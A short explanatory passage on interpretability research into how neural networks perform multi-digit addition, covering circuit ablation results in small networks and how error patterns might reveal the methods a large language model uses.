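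This network's errors come from the same method as its correct answers, not from a separate way of guessing. The method gets nearly 99 sums in 100 right. The later study used the failures to build better networks, with two or three layers and extra training examples containing long runs of carries. Of 46 networks, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million problems, and all 27 of those that could add contained the same basic circuit. In one of them, the researchers kept only the 48 of 152 parts that their analysis had identified, and the network retained 94 percent of its accuracy. When they instead kept 48 parts chosen at random, the network got no answers right.

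A network trained only to add is unlikely to learn several methods, but a general language model may have learned many. If Gemini 2.5 Pro does change its method with the length of the numbers, its errors on 60-digit sums may not show how it solves 20-digit ones. Researchers can reduce the risk of confusing one method with another by comparing problems that differ as little as possible, such as two sums of the same length that differ only in whether a carry passes through one column or two. An explanation drawn from the errors should predict which of the two sums the model gets right.
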